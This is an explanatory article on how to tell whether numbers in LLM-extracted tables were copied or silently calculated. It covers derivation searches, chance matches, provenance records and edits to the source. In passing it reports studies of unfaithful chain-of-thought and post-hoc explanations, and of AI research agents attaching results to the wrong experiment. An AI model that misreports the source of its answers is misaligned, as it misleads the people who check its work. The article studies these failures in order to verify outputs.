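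As in the earlier test of Claude 2, the scoring rules don't distinguish calculated numbers from numbers stated in the source. In the six reviews, Gartlehner and colleagues checked whether entries agreed factually, even if they were presented differently. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, sorted errors into missing, incorrect, fabricated and other data. These categories also leave correct calculated values uncounted.

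The alloy study even gave credit for a derived answer. One text described replacing the copper in the alloy AlCoCrCuFeNi with molybdenum. The model returned AlCoCrMoFeNi, which the review article had left out, and the researchers counted it as a valid new entry. Gulikers came closer to measuring disclosure, because the prompt told the models to mark any standard deviation they had derived. But the scores used only the numbers, so leaving out the mark didn't lower a model's score.

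Other researchers might count the same answer as a hallucination. *MeasHalu* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) classifies measurement errors and defines fabrication as including "fictitious values absent from the source text". A correctly calculated 17 is absent from the text, though not fictitious, and none of the paper's other categories for quantities fits it better. The paper also criticises extraction systems that infer chemical formulas the text doesn't contain. A published fabrication rate may therefore include or exclude correct derived values, depending on the definition.

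### A study that would count them

The rheumatology abstracts would be a good starting point, because human reviewers have already recorded whether each one gives the total number of patients or only the number in each arm. A researcher could ask a model how many patients the abstract says the trial randomised, and let it answer with a number, "not stated" or a number with a note. The researcher would have to remove the request for an explanation, since it prompts the model to disclose its working.

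For every abstract that gives only the arms, a total must be a derived value. Suppose there are 100 such abstracts and the model answers as follows:

| Answer | Abstracts | Undisclosed derivation? |
|---|---|---|
| "Not stated" | 10 | No |
| Correct total with a note that the model added the arms | 25 | No |
| Correct total without a note | 60 | Yes |
| Wrong total from a faulty addition, without a note | 5 | Yes |

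The usual scoring would give this model 85% for its correct totals, but its rate of undisclosed derivation would be 65%. The study would also measure the error rate per calculation, which is missing from the six reviews and would be 5 out of 90 here. Abstracts that print the total would be the comparison, since a model that adds notes to those totals too isn't distinguishing copied numbers from calculated ones.

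The researcher could then repeat the test with a number-only field, or by simply asking the model how many patients took part. To cover more than addition, the study would also need articles that omit a percentage, an overall mean or a standard deviation but print the numbers needed to calculate it.

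## Finding calculated numbers by comparing the answer with the source

A study like that depends on people having already recorded what each abstract prints. Someone with an ordinary extracted table and the article behind it has to work this out, usually with no log of the operands and no chance to run the model again. They can do it in four steps:

1. Put the numbers in the answer and the source into the same form, allowing for units and rounding.
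2. Look for each reported number in the source. This is the value-in-source check.
3. For each number that isn't there, look for a short calculation that gives it, such as a sum, difference, mean or ratio of source numbers. This is a derivation search.
4. Decide whether the calculation makes sense for what the number is supposed to describe.

A program can easily do the first three steps. The fourth is harder, and without it the others often mislead.

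### Putting the numbers in the same form

The same number can be written differently in the source and the answer, such as 0.405 and 40.5%, or even within one article. *TableTale* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that links the text of scientific papers to their tables. One example is a paper that gives a model's size as 1.6T parameters in a sentence and 1.57E+12 in a table. Both mean about 1.6 trillion, but a program that compares characters would treat them as different numbers.

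A simple way to allow for rounding is to round the source number to as many decimal places as the reported number and check whether the two match. A printed 40.48 then supports a reported 40.5, but not the reverse, because a source that prints 40.5 doesn't contain the extra digit.

Poor matching causes false alarms. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) used an automatic check to look for made-up amounts in summaries of company filings. On 40 excerpts from real filings that contained amounts, the check flagged 35% of the summaries by an ordinary open model. Li and Liu inspected the flagged summaries by hand and found that the model had copied the amounts faithfully from the filings, in forms such as "$X million" that the check failed to match.

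### Looking for the number in the source

Suppose the source is a table that gives only the sizes of three arms in the psoriasis trial (42, 39 and 43) and the number of men in each (25, 20 and 32). None of Claude's six figures for women appears in it, so all six go on to the derivation search.

The real article would give a different result for the 17 women on placebo. Its title mentions interleukin 17A, so a program that looks for 17 anywhere in the text would find it there and accept the number of women as a stated value. *Bridging Quantities in Tables and Text* (Ibrahim, Riedewald and colleagues, 2019) avoids some such matches by leaving out dates, phone numbers, headings, reference numbers and names such as "Win10". But a trial report may well contain other 17s, such as a count of side effects or week 17 of treatment.

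A match is useful only if the two numbers have the same binding, meaning that they refer to the same entity, concept, period, unit and scope. The 17 refers to women in the placebo arm at the start of the trial. If the only 17 in the article is a number of headaches, the article doesn't state the number of women.

### Searching for a calculation

The six numbers in the simplified table form 15 pairs. Each pair has a sum, a difference, a mean and two ratios, so a search of all pairs produces 75 results. The next table compares these results with Claude's figures.

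| Reported for women | Match from two numbers | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 42 − 25 | 42 − 25 |
| 19 | 39 − 20 | 39 − 20 |
| 11 | 43 − 32 | 43 − 32 |
| 40.5% | (42 + 39) ÷ 2 | (42 − 25) ÷ 42 |
| 48.7% | None | (39 − 20) ÷ 39 |
| 25.6% | None | (43 − 32) ÷ 43 |

The search finds the correct calculation for all three counts. It doesn't find the calculations for the percentages, because each needs a subtraction followed by a division. For 40.5%, it returns a wrong calculation, the average size of the placebo and 64 mg arms, which happens to be 40.5 people.

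Adding one formula, (*a* − *b*) ÷ *a*, fixes all three percentages. Ibrahim and colleagues include this formula in their system, BriQ, which links numbers in the text of a web page to a table on the same page. The text of one page has "a total of 123 patients", but the table gives only the number with each side effect: 35, 38, 34, 11 and 5. BriQ adds "virtual cells" to the table for such results. These cells hold the total of every row and column, and the difference, percentage and relative change for pairs of cells in the same row or column. The average table had 19 real cells and 220 virtual ones.

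When Ibrahim and colleagues tested the system on human-annotated pages, only 0.1% of the 687,321 possible pairings between a number in the text and a cell were correct.

| What the number in the text refers to | Share of the system's links that were right | Share of correct links that it found |
|---|---|---|
| One printed cell | 84% | 75% |
| Sum | 71% | 74% |
| Difference | 33% | 62% |
| Percentage | 75% | 10% |
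| Relative change | 30% | 20% |

Ibrahim and colleagues' system identified sums nearly as well as numbers printed in table cells, but two-thirds of the differences it proposed were wrong, and it missed nine in ten percentages. They attribute the poor results for percentages and relative changes to their rarity in the data. The system dates from 2019, and a current language model would probably choose between candidate matches better.

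Rounding also affects the operands. One article that the system failed to link reports that bond funds took in $7.32 billion in August. The table lists 5.82 for taxable funds and 1.49 for municipal funds, which add up to 7.31. Each of the two figures could be off by up to 0.005, so the real total could be anywhere from 7.30 to 7.32. A search that requires an exact sum would reject the right calculation.

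When a search succeeds, the result should include the operands and the formula. In *HiTab* (2021), a collection of tables with matching sentences, annotators recorded both as spreadsheet formulas. For example, they wrote =G23−G24 for "10 points higher", so anyone can find the two cells and repeat the subtraction.

### How often a match is a coincidence

False matches like the one for 40.5% are common because even a short source produces many candidates. A source with 12 numbers has 66 pairs, which give 66 sums, 66 differences, 66 means and 132 ratios, or 330 candidates in all.

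Suppose a program compares only the digits and ignores the decimal point, so that 405 matches 40.5 and 0.405. There are 900 possible three-digit combinations, from 100 to 999. If the candidates are spread evenly over them, each has a 1 in 900 chance of matching a random three-digit number. The chance that at least one of them matches is

1 − (1 − 1/900)³³⁰ = 0.31, or 31%.

A five-digit number has 90,000 possible values, so the chance of a coincidental match is only about 0.4%. That chance rises quickly with more source numbers or longer calculations. The middle column of results below also includes the 880 sums and differences of three numbers.

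| Digits in the reported number | 12 source numbers, pairs only | 12 source numbers, pairs and triples | 40 source numbers, pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 31% | 74% | 99% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 13% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.2% |

These figures are rough, because real numbers aren't spread evenly and a careful program would also compare decimal points and units. But most articles contain far more than 12 numbers, and most percentages in them have two or three digits. Finding a calculation that gives a number like 40.5 is therefore almost no evidence that the model did that calculation.

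This kind of search can find a match even for a fabricated value. One of Li and Liu's excerpts, about the growth of a data-centre business, contains only two numbers, the year 2025 and a rise of 142%. A model they had trained on financial texts wrote that the business grew by 14%. Li and Liu trace such figures to stock phrases the model memorised in training. But 2025 ÷ 142 is 14.3, so a search that treats the year as an ordinary number would classify the made-up 14 as a derived value.

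Developers of question-answering models have measured the same problem. DROP, the set of questions about Wikipedia passages, gives the right answers without the working, so developers search for calculations that produce each answer and train on those. In *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, Min, Chen and colleagues (2019) searched for equations with two numbers and found an average of 8.2, with a median of 3, for each question with a numerical answer.

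One question asks how many yards longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. The answer is 4, and the right equation is 40 − 36. The search also found 41 − 37, where 41 is the length of a touchdown pass and 37 is the length of one of Bironas's field goals, and 10 − 6, where 10 is the length of another pass and 6 is part of the team's win–loss record.

### Choosing the calculation that fits

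The wording of the question, or the field name in extraction, can show which of these equations is right when the digits alone can't. "Women on placebo, %" rules out the average size of two arms, because that average is a number of people. If a model had reported 22 women on placebo, the search would find 42 − 20, but the 20 is the number of men in the 64 mg arm.

Restricting the search to calculations that fit the field also makes coincidences rarer. If only five of the 330 candidates make sense for the field, the chance of a coincidental match with a random three-digit number falls from 31% to about 0.6%. A formula that works in several rows is even stronger evidence. Subtracting the number of men from the number of participants gives the reported number of women in all three arms, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

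*A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) used the question's wording to choose between matching calculations automatically. A second model learned to reconstruct the question from the passage and a candidate calculation, and the method kept the calculation that made the real question most likely. A model trained this way got 70.0% of DROP's numerical questions right, compared with 55.4% for one trained on all the matching calculations. An earlier method that relied on the model's own confidence reached 69.1%, so using the wording helped only slightly more.

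Another method starts with the meaning and calculates only once. Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *TABVER*, check claims against tables, such as the claim that a place called Ortegal had a population larger than 12,000 in 2018. A language model first turns the claim into a question about Ortegal's total population that year. It then picks the populations of the four municipalities from the table and adds them:

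3,945 + 1,126 + 1,363 + 5,804 = 12,238

The output is "SUM 12,238", which Aly and Vlachos call an arithmetic expression, meaning the name of the function followed by its result. If the total had appeared in the table, the expression would start with COPY. The function's name therefore shows whether a value was stated or derived, which Claude's table doesn't show.

The software stops the model from extracting numbers that aren't in the table and from using functions outside a short list, which includes counts, sums, differences and averages. Without these restrictions, accuracy on claims involving numbers fell from 71.4% to 66.2%. In a sample of 160 claims, the model chose the right function 76% of the time. It chose correctly for all the sums and 90% of the copied values, but for only 46% of the counts and 17% of the differences. The poor result for differences matters because the number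 of women in the psoriasis trial is a difference. But the model had only seven billion parameters and 64 training examples, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

To check Claude's table this way, a user could ask a model how many women received placebo, require an arithmetic expression based on the article, and compare the result with 17. A match would show that 17 follows from the article, but not how Claude got it.

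A simpler option is to give a language model the answer and the source and ask it to sort the claims. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), a test of AI-written reports on cryptocurrencies, prompts the checking model to be lenient with formatting and rounding and to look for values it can derive by conversion or calculation. The model should label a claim as fabricated only if it can neither find nor derive it. This avoids labeling correct calculations as fabricated, but it also counts derivable values as verified, so someone looking for undisclosed calculations would have to list those values separately.

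### Numbers in papers by AI research agents

The best evidence on checking numbers against a source comes from AI agents that run experiments and write papers about them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used a public benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. The benchmark's AI judge judged that only 21 of the 135 papers met its standards of research integrity. The benchmark also published the agents' files, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues could compare the numbers in a paper with the recorded results. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand.

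| Label | Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 | A result file gives this value for the quantity described |
| Wrong source | 47 | The value occurs only for something else, such as another experiment |
| Not found | 6 | Nothing in the files supports the value |
| Not a claim | 45 | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake |

Most of the 53 unsupported numbers were therefore somewhere in the files. In one case, an agent reported an error of 0.045 that was the standard deviation from a different run. In another, an agent credited its own method with a result from the method it was comparing against.

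A value-in-source check, which looks for each reported number in the agent's files, misses most of these mistakes. It accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the first sample and 87% in a second sample that the researchers had kept separate. An agent's files contain thousands of numbers, so almost any reported number matches one of them. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered numbers still matched a number in the files.

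Their own checker adds two tests. The first compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching number in the files. For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and a result file listed "half_chain_entropy_bits" as 0.87487. This pair scored 0.38, above the threshold of 0.12. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the files. The best match, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the number.

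The second test, called decoy calibration, uses wrong numbers close to the reported one as decoys. For 0.4583, the checker tries ten decoys between 0.4573 and 0.4593. If any decoy matches something in the files with an equally good score, the real number's match could also be a coincidence, so the checker doesn't certify the number.

The researchers measured what each test adds, using the 211 labelled numbers that were real claims and a separate set of decoys.

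| Rule | Numbers accepted | Traceable among them | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 (76%) | 87.4% |
| The context also matches | 103 | 95 (92%) | 18.9% |
| It also beats every decoy | 85 | 78 (92%) | 1.3% |

The context test removes the most numbers taken from the wrong source. The decoy test doesn't make the accepted numbers more reliable, judged by the human labels, and it rejects 17 traceable numbers. It helps against wrong numbers that appear near a plausible label by chance. These were rare in this sample but would matter if an agent made numbers up.

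The full checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable. The checker covers only about 23% of the claims in the papers. The share in the table is higher because the researchers deliberately labelled extra certified numbers.

They gave the same evidence to Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 from the wrong source. In the samples not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable.

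The checker doesn't test whether a number can be calculated from recorded values. If an agent records accuracies of 80% and 84% and writes that accuracy rose by 5%, the checker looks only for an entry that matches the 5%. It also skips whole numbers, so it would never check a figure like 17 women. The checker certified only 14% of the numbers from one agent, Opus 5.5, although 99% of them occurred somewhere in the agent's files. When the researchers read 14 of the uncertified claims, they found that some values were traceable, but that the agent had calculated others while writing and never saved them.

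The study's main finding is that, after weighting, an estimated 81% of unsupported numbers are real results attached to the wrong thing. This estimate is probably too high, though the data don't show by how much. A number that an agent calculated or invented would often match some unrelated entry, as the altered numbers did, and could then be counted in the "wrong source" group. For example, one reported multiplier of 1.57 appeared only in a line recording a time of 1.57 seconds. A multiplier is normally a ratio, so the agent may well have calculated it. Other cases, such as the standard deviation, fit their entries too closely to be accidents.

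Decoys could also test a derivation search. With the six numbers from the psoriasis trial, the ten decoys for 17 would be 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 19, 21, 23, 25 and 27. Four of them (7, 11, 19 and 23) are also differences between two of the six numbers, and 25 is printed in the table, so a subtraction that gives 17 is weak evidence by itself. The match is convincing because 42 and 25 are the total and the number of men in the same arm.

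### Why "not found" does not mean "fabricated"

When a value-in-source check doesn't find a number, the model may have calculated it, remembered it from training or made it up. The source may also contain the number, but in a format the check failed to match, as in Li and Liu's false alarms, or in an image it can't read. The check gives the same result in all these cases.

A derivation search identifies some calculated numbers, but a failed search shows only that none of the calculations it tried gives the number. The two-number search found nothing for 48.7%, although that figure was correct.

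Alfaqeeh and colleagues likewise conclude that the files alone can't show that any of their six "not found" numbers was fabricated. Some came from earlier literature, some seemed to be calculations that the agent hadn't saved, and some had no apparent source. The checker's failure to certify a claim is even less informative, because the researchers estimate that 72% of the uncertified claims in the first sample were traceable, and 57% in the second.

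A fair report would therefore call such a number "unexplained" and leave it for a person to check. That person can look at the figures and appendices, or try a formula that the program didn't include.

### What the comparison misses

Some derived values happen to equal a number in the source. The procedure then stops at the second step, before anyone looks for a calculation. This is common with short numbers. If an article contains 200 different three-digit numbers and their digits are spread evenly, a derived three-digit value has about a 20% chance of equalling one of them. Running the derivation search whenever the binding doesn't fit, even if the number is in the source, solves this problem. It won't help if the printed number has a similar label, such as the number of women in another arm.

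The search can also miss long calculations. When Dua and colleagues trained a model on DROP, they searched only for sums and differences of two numbers, because the number of possible calculations grows exponentially as more numbers are included and many matches would be noise. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) extends the search to three numbers and adds subtraction from 100, which would find that 40.5% are women when the source states only that 59.5% are men. Min and colleagues report that equations with two numbers cover 93% of the numerical questions in their development set, so the other 7% need a longer or different calculation.

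Extraction often requires calculations that use more than two numbers. The weighted mean of 61 in the two-dose example uses four, and the standard deviation of the merged group uses more.

Searching for every calculation of this length would produce too many chance matches to be useful. With 12 source numbers, including the sums and differences of four numbers brings the number of candidates to 5,170, and a random three-digit number would match at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A checker can find a long calculation only by starting with a formula that fits the field, such as a weighted mean, and testing whether the source's numbers give the reported value.

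## Questioning the model and changing the source

Besides comparing the table with the source article, a user who can still run the model that filled in the table can ask it about a number, read its reasoning, or change the article and see whether the answer changes.

### Asking for the exact words

The simplest check is to ask the model where the number appears in the article and have it quote the exact words. If the number is 17 women on placebo, the model could reply in several ways.

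| The model's reply | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|
| A quotation that is in the article and gives 17 women on placebo | The article states the number |
| A quotation that is in the article but gives only 42 participants and 25 men | The number is probably derived, and the user can redo the subtraction |
| A quotation that isn't in the article | The quotation is wrong, and the number's origin is still unknown |
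| "The article doesn't print this number" | The number is probably derived or fabricated, but the model may have overlooked it |

A quotation helps because the user can look it up in the article without trusting the model. If the article does give 17 women on placebo, the number counts as stated, even if the model originally got it by subtracting. The question should allow the last reply in the table, because a model required to quote may pick a passage that only looks close.

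The model's explanation of how it got the number is much weaker evidence, because the model may compose that explanation afterwards, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36 + 59.

A model can also choose a citation after it has settled on an answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose passage supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose passage the model used. The paper also introduced a test, which Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated with a small open model in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. When asked who plays the Joker in a Batman film, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

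Planted words attracted the citation in 9–15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. A model asked for the source of its 17 might similarly cite a sentence about week 17 of treatment, so the user has to check what the quoted number refers to.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured how well models report what influenced them. They gave eleven leading models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming any supplied information the answer relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as decisive if a model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in the four reruns.

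Nine of the models credited a decisive suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Training one small model on the results of such reruns raised its accuracy in reporting whether a suggestion mattered from chance level to 86%, averaged over decisive and irrelevant suggestions. None of these questions involved extracting a number, but the results are a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of where its answer came from.

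### Same values, different quotes

Elicit, an AI assistant for literature reviews, supplies a supporting quote and a brief explanation of its reasoning with each value it extracts. *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* (Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these stay the same when someone repeats the extraction. The researchers took eight articles from each of seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences and extracted ten items per article. Other team members then ran the same prompts on the same files from their own accounts. The researchers excluded three items because of errors in the prompts, which left 536 pairs of answers to compare.

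Elicit made its "high-accuracy" mode the default for everyone before the researchers analysed the results, so they repeated the whole extraction and compared it with the first round.

| Compared with the first round | Second account | High-accuracy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Same value | 476 (88.8%) | 412 (76.9%) |
| Same quote | 200 (37.3%) | 51 (9.5%) |
| Different quote | 248 (46.3%) | 412 (76.9%) |
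| Quote missing in at least one round | 88 (16.4%) | 73 (13.6%) |
| Same reasoning | 158 (29.5%) | 0 |

The study's abstract gives the agreement between accounts as 90% for values, 46% for quotes and 30% for reasoning. The 46% seems to be a mistake, since it is the share of quotes that differed. By the study's counts, 37% matched.

An article can support the same value in two places, and two accounts of the reasoning can differ only in wording, so a different quote may still be correct. But if the quote often changes while the value stays the same, it is poor evidence of how Elicit found the value. The high-accuracy column compares two versions of Elicit, so it doesn't show how repeatable the new mode is. That mode was also slightly less accurate against the human answers, at 82.1% compared with 86.6% in the first round.

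Lagisz and colleagues mostly extracted facts such as the study species or whether the authors declared conflicts of interest. They avoided the numbers used to calculate effects because their version of Elicit couldn't read tables or figures, so the test provides little evidence about calculated numbers. On one item, though, Elicit's reasoning exposed an inference. The item asked whether an article explicitly stated its authors' contributions. Elicit answered yes for articles that only mentioned two authors screening studies or extracting data, and its reasoning showed that it relied on this mention.

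### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could record the calculation as it happens, but users can't always see the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI showed only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic's interface could return the full text or a summary, but for some models it left the reasoning out by default. A summary may omit a step as small as 42 − 25.

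Even the full reasoning text may be incomplete. A 2025 Anthropic study added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favours option A, and checked whether models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and the open model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same kinds of hint with 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so the reasoning is worth reading when it is available.

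*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete rather than false, since no short text can describe everything a model computes. This is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help someone find undisclosed calculations, because the explanation may have left out the subtraction.

Using a hint is also easier than doing most calculations. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR tested whether difficulty affects how often models show their reasoning. It gave models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Models could use some clues without writing anything down, while others took several steps to work out. Among 21,272 attempts with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model may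 have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. With the simplest clues, models often did neither.

That result suggests that a model's chain of thought will usually show how it calculated a standard deviation from a confidence interval, because models rarely do this correctly without writing out the steps. The chain of thought is less reliable for totals and remainders, which extraction often requires, because models can calculate these in a forward pass.

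METR also built a detector that recognised 99% of the attempts that used even the simplest clues. But those problems were too hard for the models, so reasoning that reached the right answer without a real solution was suspicious. Extraction has no such sign, because a line of reasoning like "women on placebo: 17" looks the same whether the model copied the number or calculated it.

Models often write out arithmetic that they could do silently. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) gave 11 models hints that took some calculation to decode. One hint was that the correct answer is "the letter (X + D) mod 4", counting A as 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves 2 when divided by 4, and the hint points to C. For every combination of model and hint type, models that followed the hint left the decoding out of their reasoning less than 30% of the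 time, including for hint types that the model could decode without written reasoning.

This is encouraging, but a model is more likely to comment on a strange hint in a single question than on one of 48 fields in a form. If the chain of thought contains "42 − 25 = 17", the model very probably calculated the number, though it could have been checking a 17 that it found in the article. A model may also calculate the 17 without writing the subtraction in its chain of thought.

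A model may also settle on an answer before it starts to write. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple probe could read the final answer from a model's internal states before the reasoning began. Pushing those states in the direction the probe had found changed the answer far more than equally strong pushes in other directions. This is evidence that the reasoning can come after the answer, but users can't check a table this way, because probing requires access to the model's internals and a probe can pick up the operands instead of the result, as Merin showed.

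### Changing one number in the source

In the remaining check, the user changes one number in a copy of the article, repeats the prompt and compares the answers. This check doesn't depend on anything the model writes about itself.

In the two-dose trial used earlier to illustrate calculation errors, the 30 patients on the low dose average 52 and the 90 patients on the high dose average 64. The form requires the mean for everyone who took the drug. The user changes the high-dose average from 64 to 72.

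| How the model gets the mean | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| It averages the two means | 58 | 62 | 4 |
| It weights them by the number of patients | 61 | 67 | 6 |
| It weights them but uses 40 patients for the low dose | 60.3 | 65.8 | 5.5 |
| It copies an adjusted mean from elsewhere in the article | 59.7 | 59.7 | 0 |

The shift equals the operand's weight in the calculation times the change in the operand:

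shift in the answer = weight × change in the source number

The change here is 8. A simple average gives each of the two means a weight of ½, so the answer moves by 4. The weighted mean gives the high dose a weight of 90 ÷ 120, or ¾, so the answer moves by 6.

In a sum, each number added has a weight of 1. In a difference, the number being subtracted has a weight of −1, so raising the number of men from 25 to 28 would lower the number of women from 17 to 14. The rule is exact for sums, differences and means with fixed weights. For a percentage with a changed denominator, or for a standard deviation, the user has to redo the whole calculation with the new number.

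The four answers in the table already differ before the edit, so recalculating them would be enough to tell them apart. Editing the source is more useful when several explanations give the same number. In the psoriasis trial, for example, 40.5 is both the percentage of women on placebo and the average size of two arms, (42 + 39) ÷ 2. If the user changes the 39 to 49, the average rises to 45.5 but the percentage stays the same.

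Changing the source could also help with long calculations, for which a search produces too many chance matches. If the source has 12 numbers, changing them one at a time takes only 12 edits. This would show which numbers affect the answer, and the amount the answer changes each time would suggest the formula.

The user has to choose edits that would produce different results under each explanation. Raising both dose means by 8 would raise the simple average and the weighted mean by 8 each, so the user would learn nothing about the weights.

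### Noise, memory and contradictions

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because software often picks its tokens partly at random. Its answers can also change when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The first figure alone would look like evidence that gender affects the model's answers.

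Khan and Bhuyan also show why a control is necessary. In one version of their test, they planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited those passages in 100% of cases without the planted words and in 79–90% with them. Without the control, the 79–90% could be mistaken for a strong effect of the planted words.

For an extracted mean, the user should therefore run the original article several times and also try an edit that shouldn't affect the answer, such as changing the year the trial began. Noise is easier to rule out with numbers than with yes-or-no answers, because it is unlikely to produce a shift of exactly 6 repeatedly. The user should look at each answer as well as the average, because a model that weights the means in only half of its runs would show an average shift of 5, which matches neither calculation.

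Yang and colleagues also apply edits in opposite directions and use regression to estimate the size and direction of the effect. If the edits changed a number, the slope of the regression line would be the weight the model gives that operand. For example, if the user replaced 64 with 56, 60, 68 and 72 in turn, a model that weights correctly would answer 55, 58, 64 and 67, a slope of 0.75.

Rounding can hide the difference between two calculations. If the model reports whole numbers, the result calculated with 40 patients rises from 60 to 66, and the correct result also rises by 6. A larger edit to the source or a request for one decimal place would distinguish the two.

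A model may also remember the original number from its training and ignore the edit, which would look like copying from elsewhere in the article. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They changed one number in school mathematics problems that three open models had solved without written reasoning. In English, the models still gave the old answer for 27–32% of the problems when they had to answer immediately and 16–25% when they could reason first. These are upper limits, because about 10% of the edits didn't change the right answer and the score seems to count a match in any of ten attempts.

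In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts and asked nine models the same questions about both versions. On arithmetic questions whose answers changed with the text, six models did significantly worse on the altered versions, by 4.7 to 7.2 percentage points. But when models failed on altered texts, they rarely gave the answer that was correct for the original. Recall therefore seems to be a limited problem for questions about a supplied document, though a user can reduce it further by testing the model on an unpublished or invented article.

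Finally, an edit can make the article contradict itself. If the table now gives 72 but the text still gives the high-dose mean as 64, the model may use the old number or mention the conflict instead of answering. Tighidet and colleagues avoided this by writing rules for each excerpt. For example, if a text reports 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the replacement numbers must also add up.

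The user should likewise change every mention of the edited number, but leave any overall mean that the article prints. If the user updated a printed mean from 61 to 67 to match the edit, a model would answer 67 whether it copied or calculated. Leaving the 61 in place risks a contradiction in the article, but a model that copies would then answer 61 and one that calculates would answer 67. A second test could change only the printed mean, from 61 to 59. A model that copies it would then answer 59, while one that calculates from the arms would still answer 61.

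### An untested method

Researchers already edit inputs to find out which ones an answer depends on. Zhou and colleagues treat rerunning a model without a piece of information as the reference standard for testing whether the answer depended on it. Liu and colleagues change single numbers to distinguish recall from calculation. But no published study seems to have used the size of the change in the answer to work out which calculation a model did, or applied such a test to numbers extracted from documents. The arithmetic behind the rule is certain, but how well the rule identifies a model's calculation in practice is unknown.

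To test whether editing a source reveals how a model calculated a number, a researcher could instruct the model to use a simple average in half of the runs and a weighted mean in the other half. Someone who didn't know which instruction the model had received would then try to identify it only from how the reported number changed after each edit. The test should include articles with many other numbers, and cases where both calculations initially give the same answer, such as averaging the means of two arms with equal numbers of patients. In those cases, changing either arm's mean moves both results equally, so only changing an arm's size can distinguish them.

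## Recording the calculation when the number is produced

Comparing an answer with its source, or rerunning the model on an edited source, means reconstructing the calculation afterward. A developer can avoid much of this work by using an output format that requires the model to give the operands and formula along with the number.

### A record for each value

A provenance record shows where a number came from. In an extraction form, it can replace the single number field with five fields: the value, its status (stated, derived or not reported), a quotation from the source, the operands and the formula. Suppose a trial report's baseline table prints "Participants: 42" and "Men: 25" for the placebo arm. The records for the number of participants and the number of women would look like this:

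| Field | Participants on placebo | Women on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 42 | 17 |
| Status | Stated | Derived |
| Quotation | "Participants: 42" | "Participants: 42"; "Men: 25" |
| Operands | None | *a* = 42, *b* = 25 |
| Formula | None | *a* − *b* |

If the report neither prints a number nor gives enough information to calculate it, the status is "not reported" and the other fields stay empty.

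A program can check most of this without a language model. For a stated value, the quotation must occur in the source and contain the value. For a derived value, each operand must pass the same test and the formula must produce the recorded value. If a model enters 17 as a stated value and quotes "Men: 25", the program rejects the record because the quotation doesn't contain 17. The program can also assign the status itself, by treating a single copied number as stated and the result of any calculation as derived.

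These fields don't record a calculation's assumptions, for example that all the remaining participants are women. A designer might add a field for them, but a program couldn't check it.

Some datasets already include similar records. *Comparability in the public olfactory record* (2026) describes a collection of smell data in which each derived value has a grade for how far the team verified it, the name of the extraction pipeline with a date, and the source sentence if the value came from text. Naming the pipeline shows that the value is a claim about the source, not the source author's own statement.

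### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

A model could calculate the 17 itself and fill in the subtraction afterwards. The record would then be another explanation written by the model, and such explanations can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 was. It is safer to have the model select the operands and the formula, and ordinary code do the calculation. The model outputs *a* − *b* with the two quotations, and the program calculates 17 and enters it in the table. The record is then accurate whatever happened inside the model, because the 17 comes from that subtraction.

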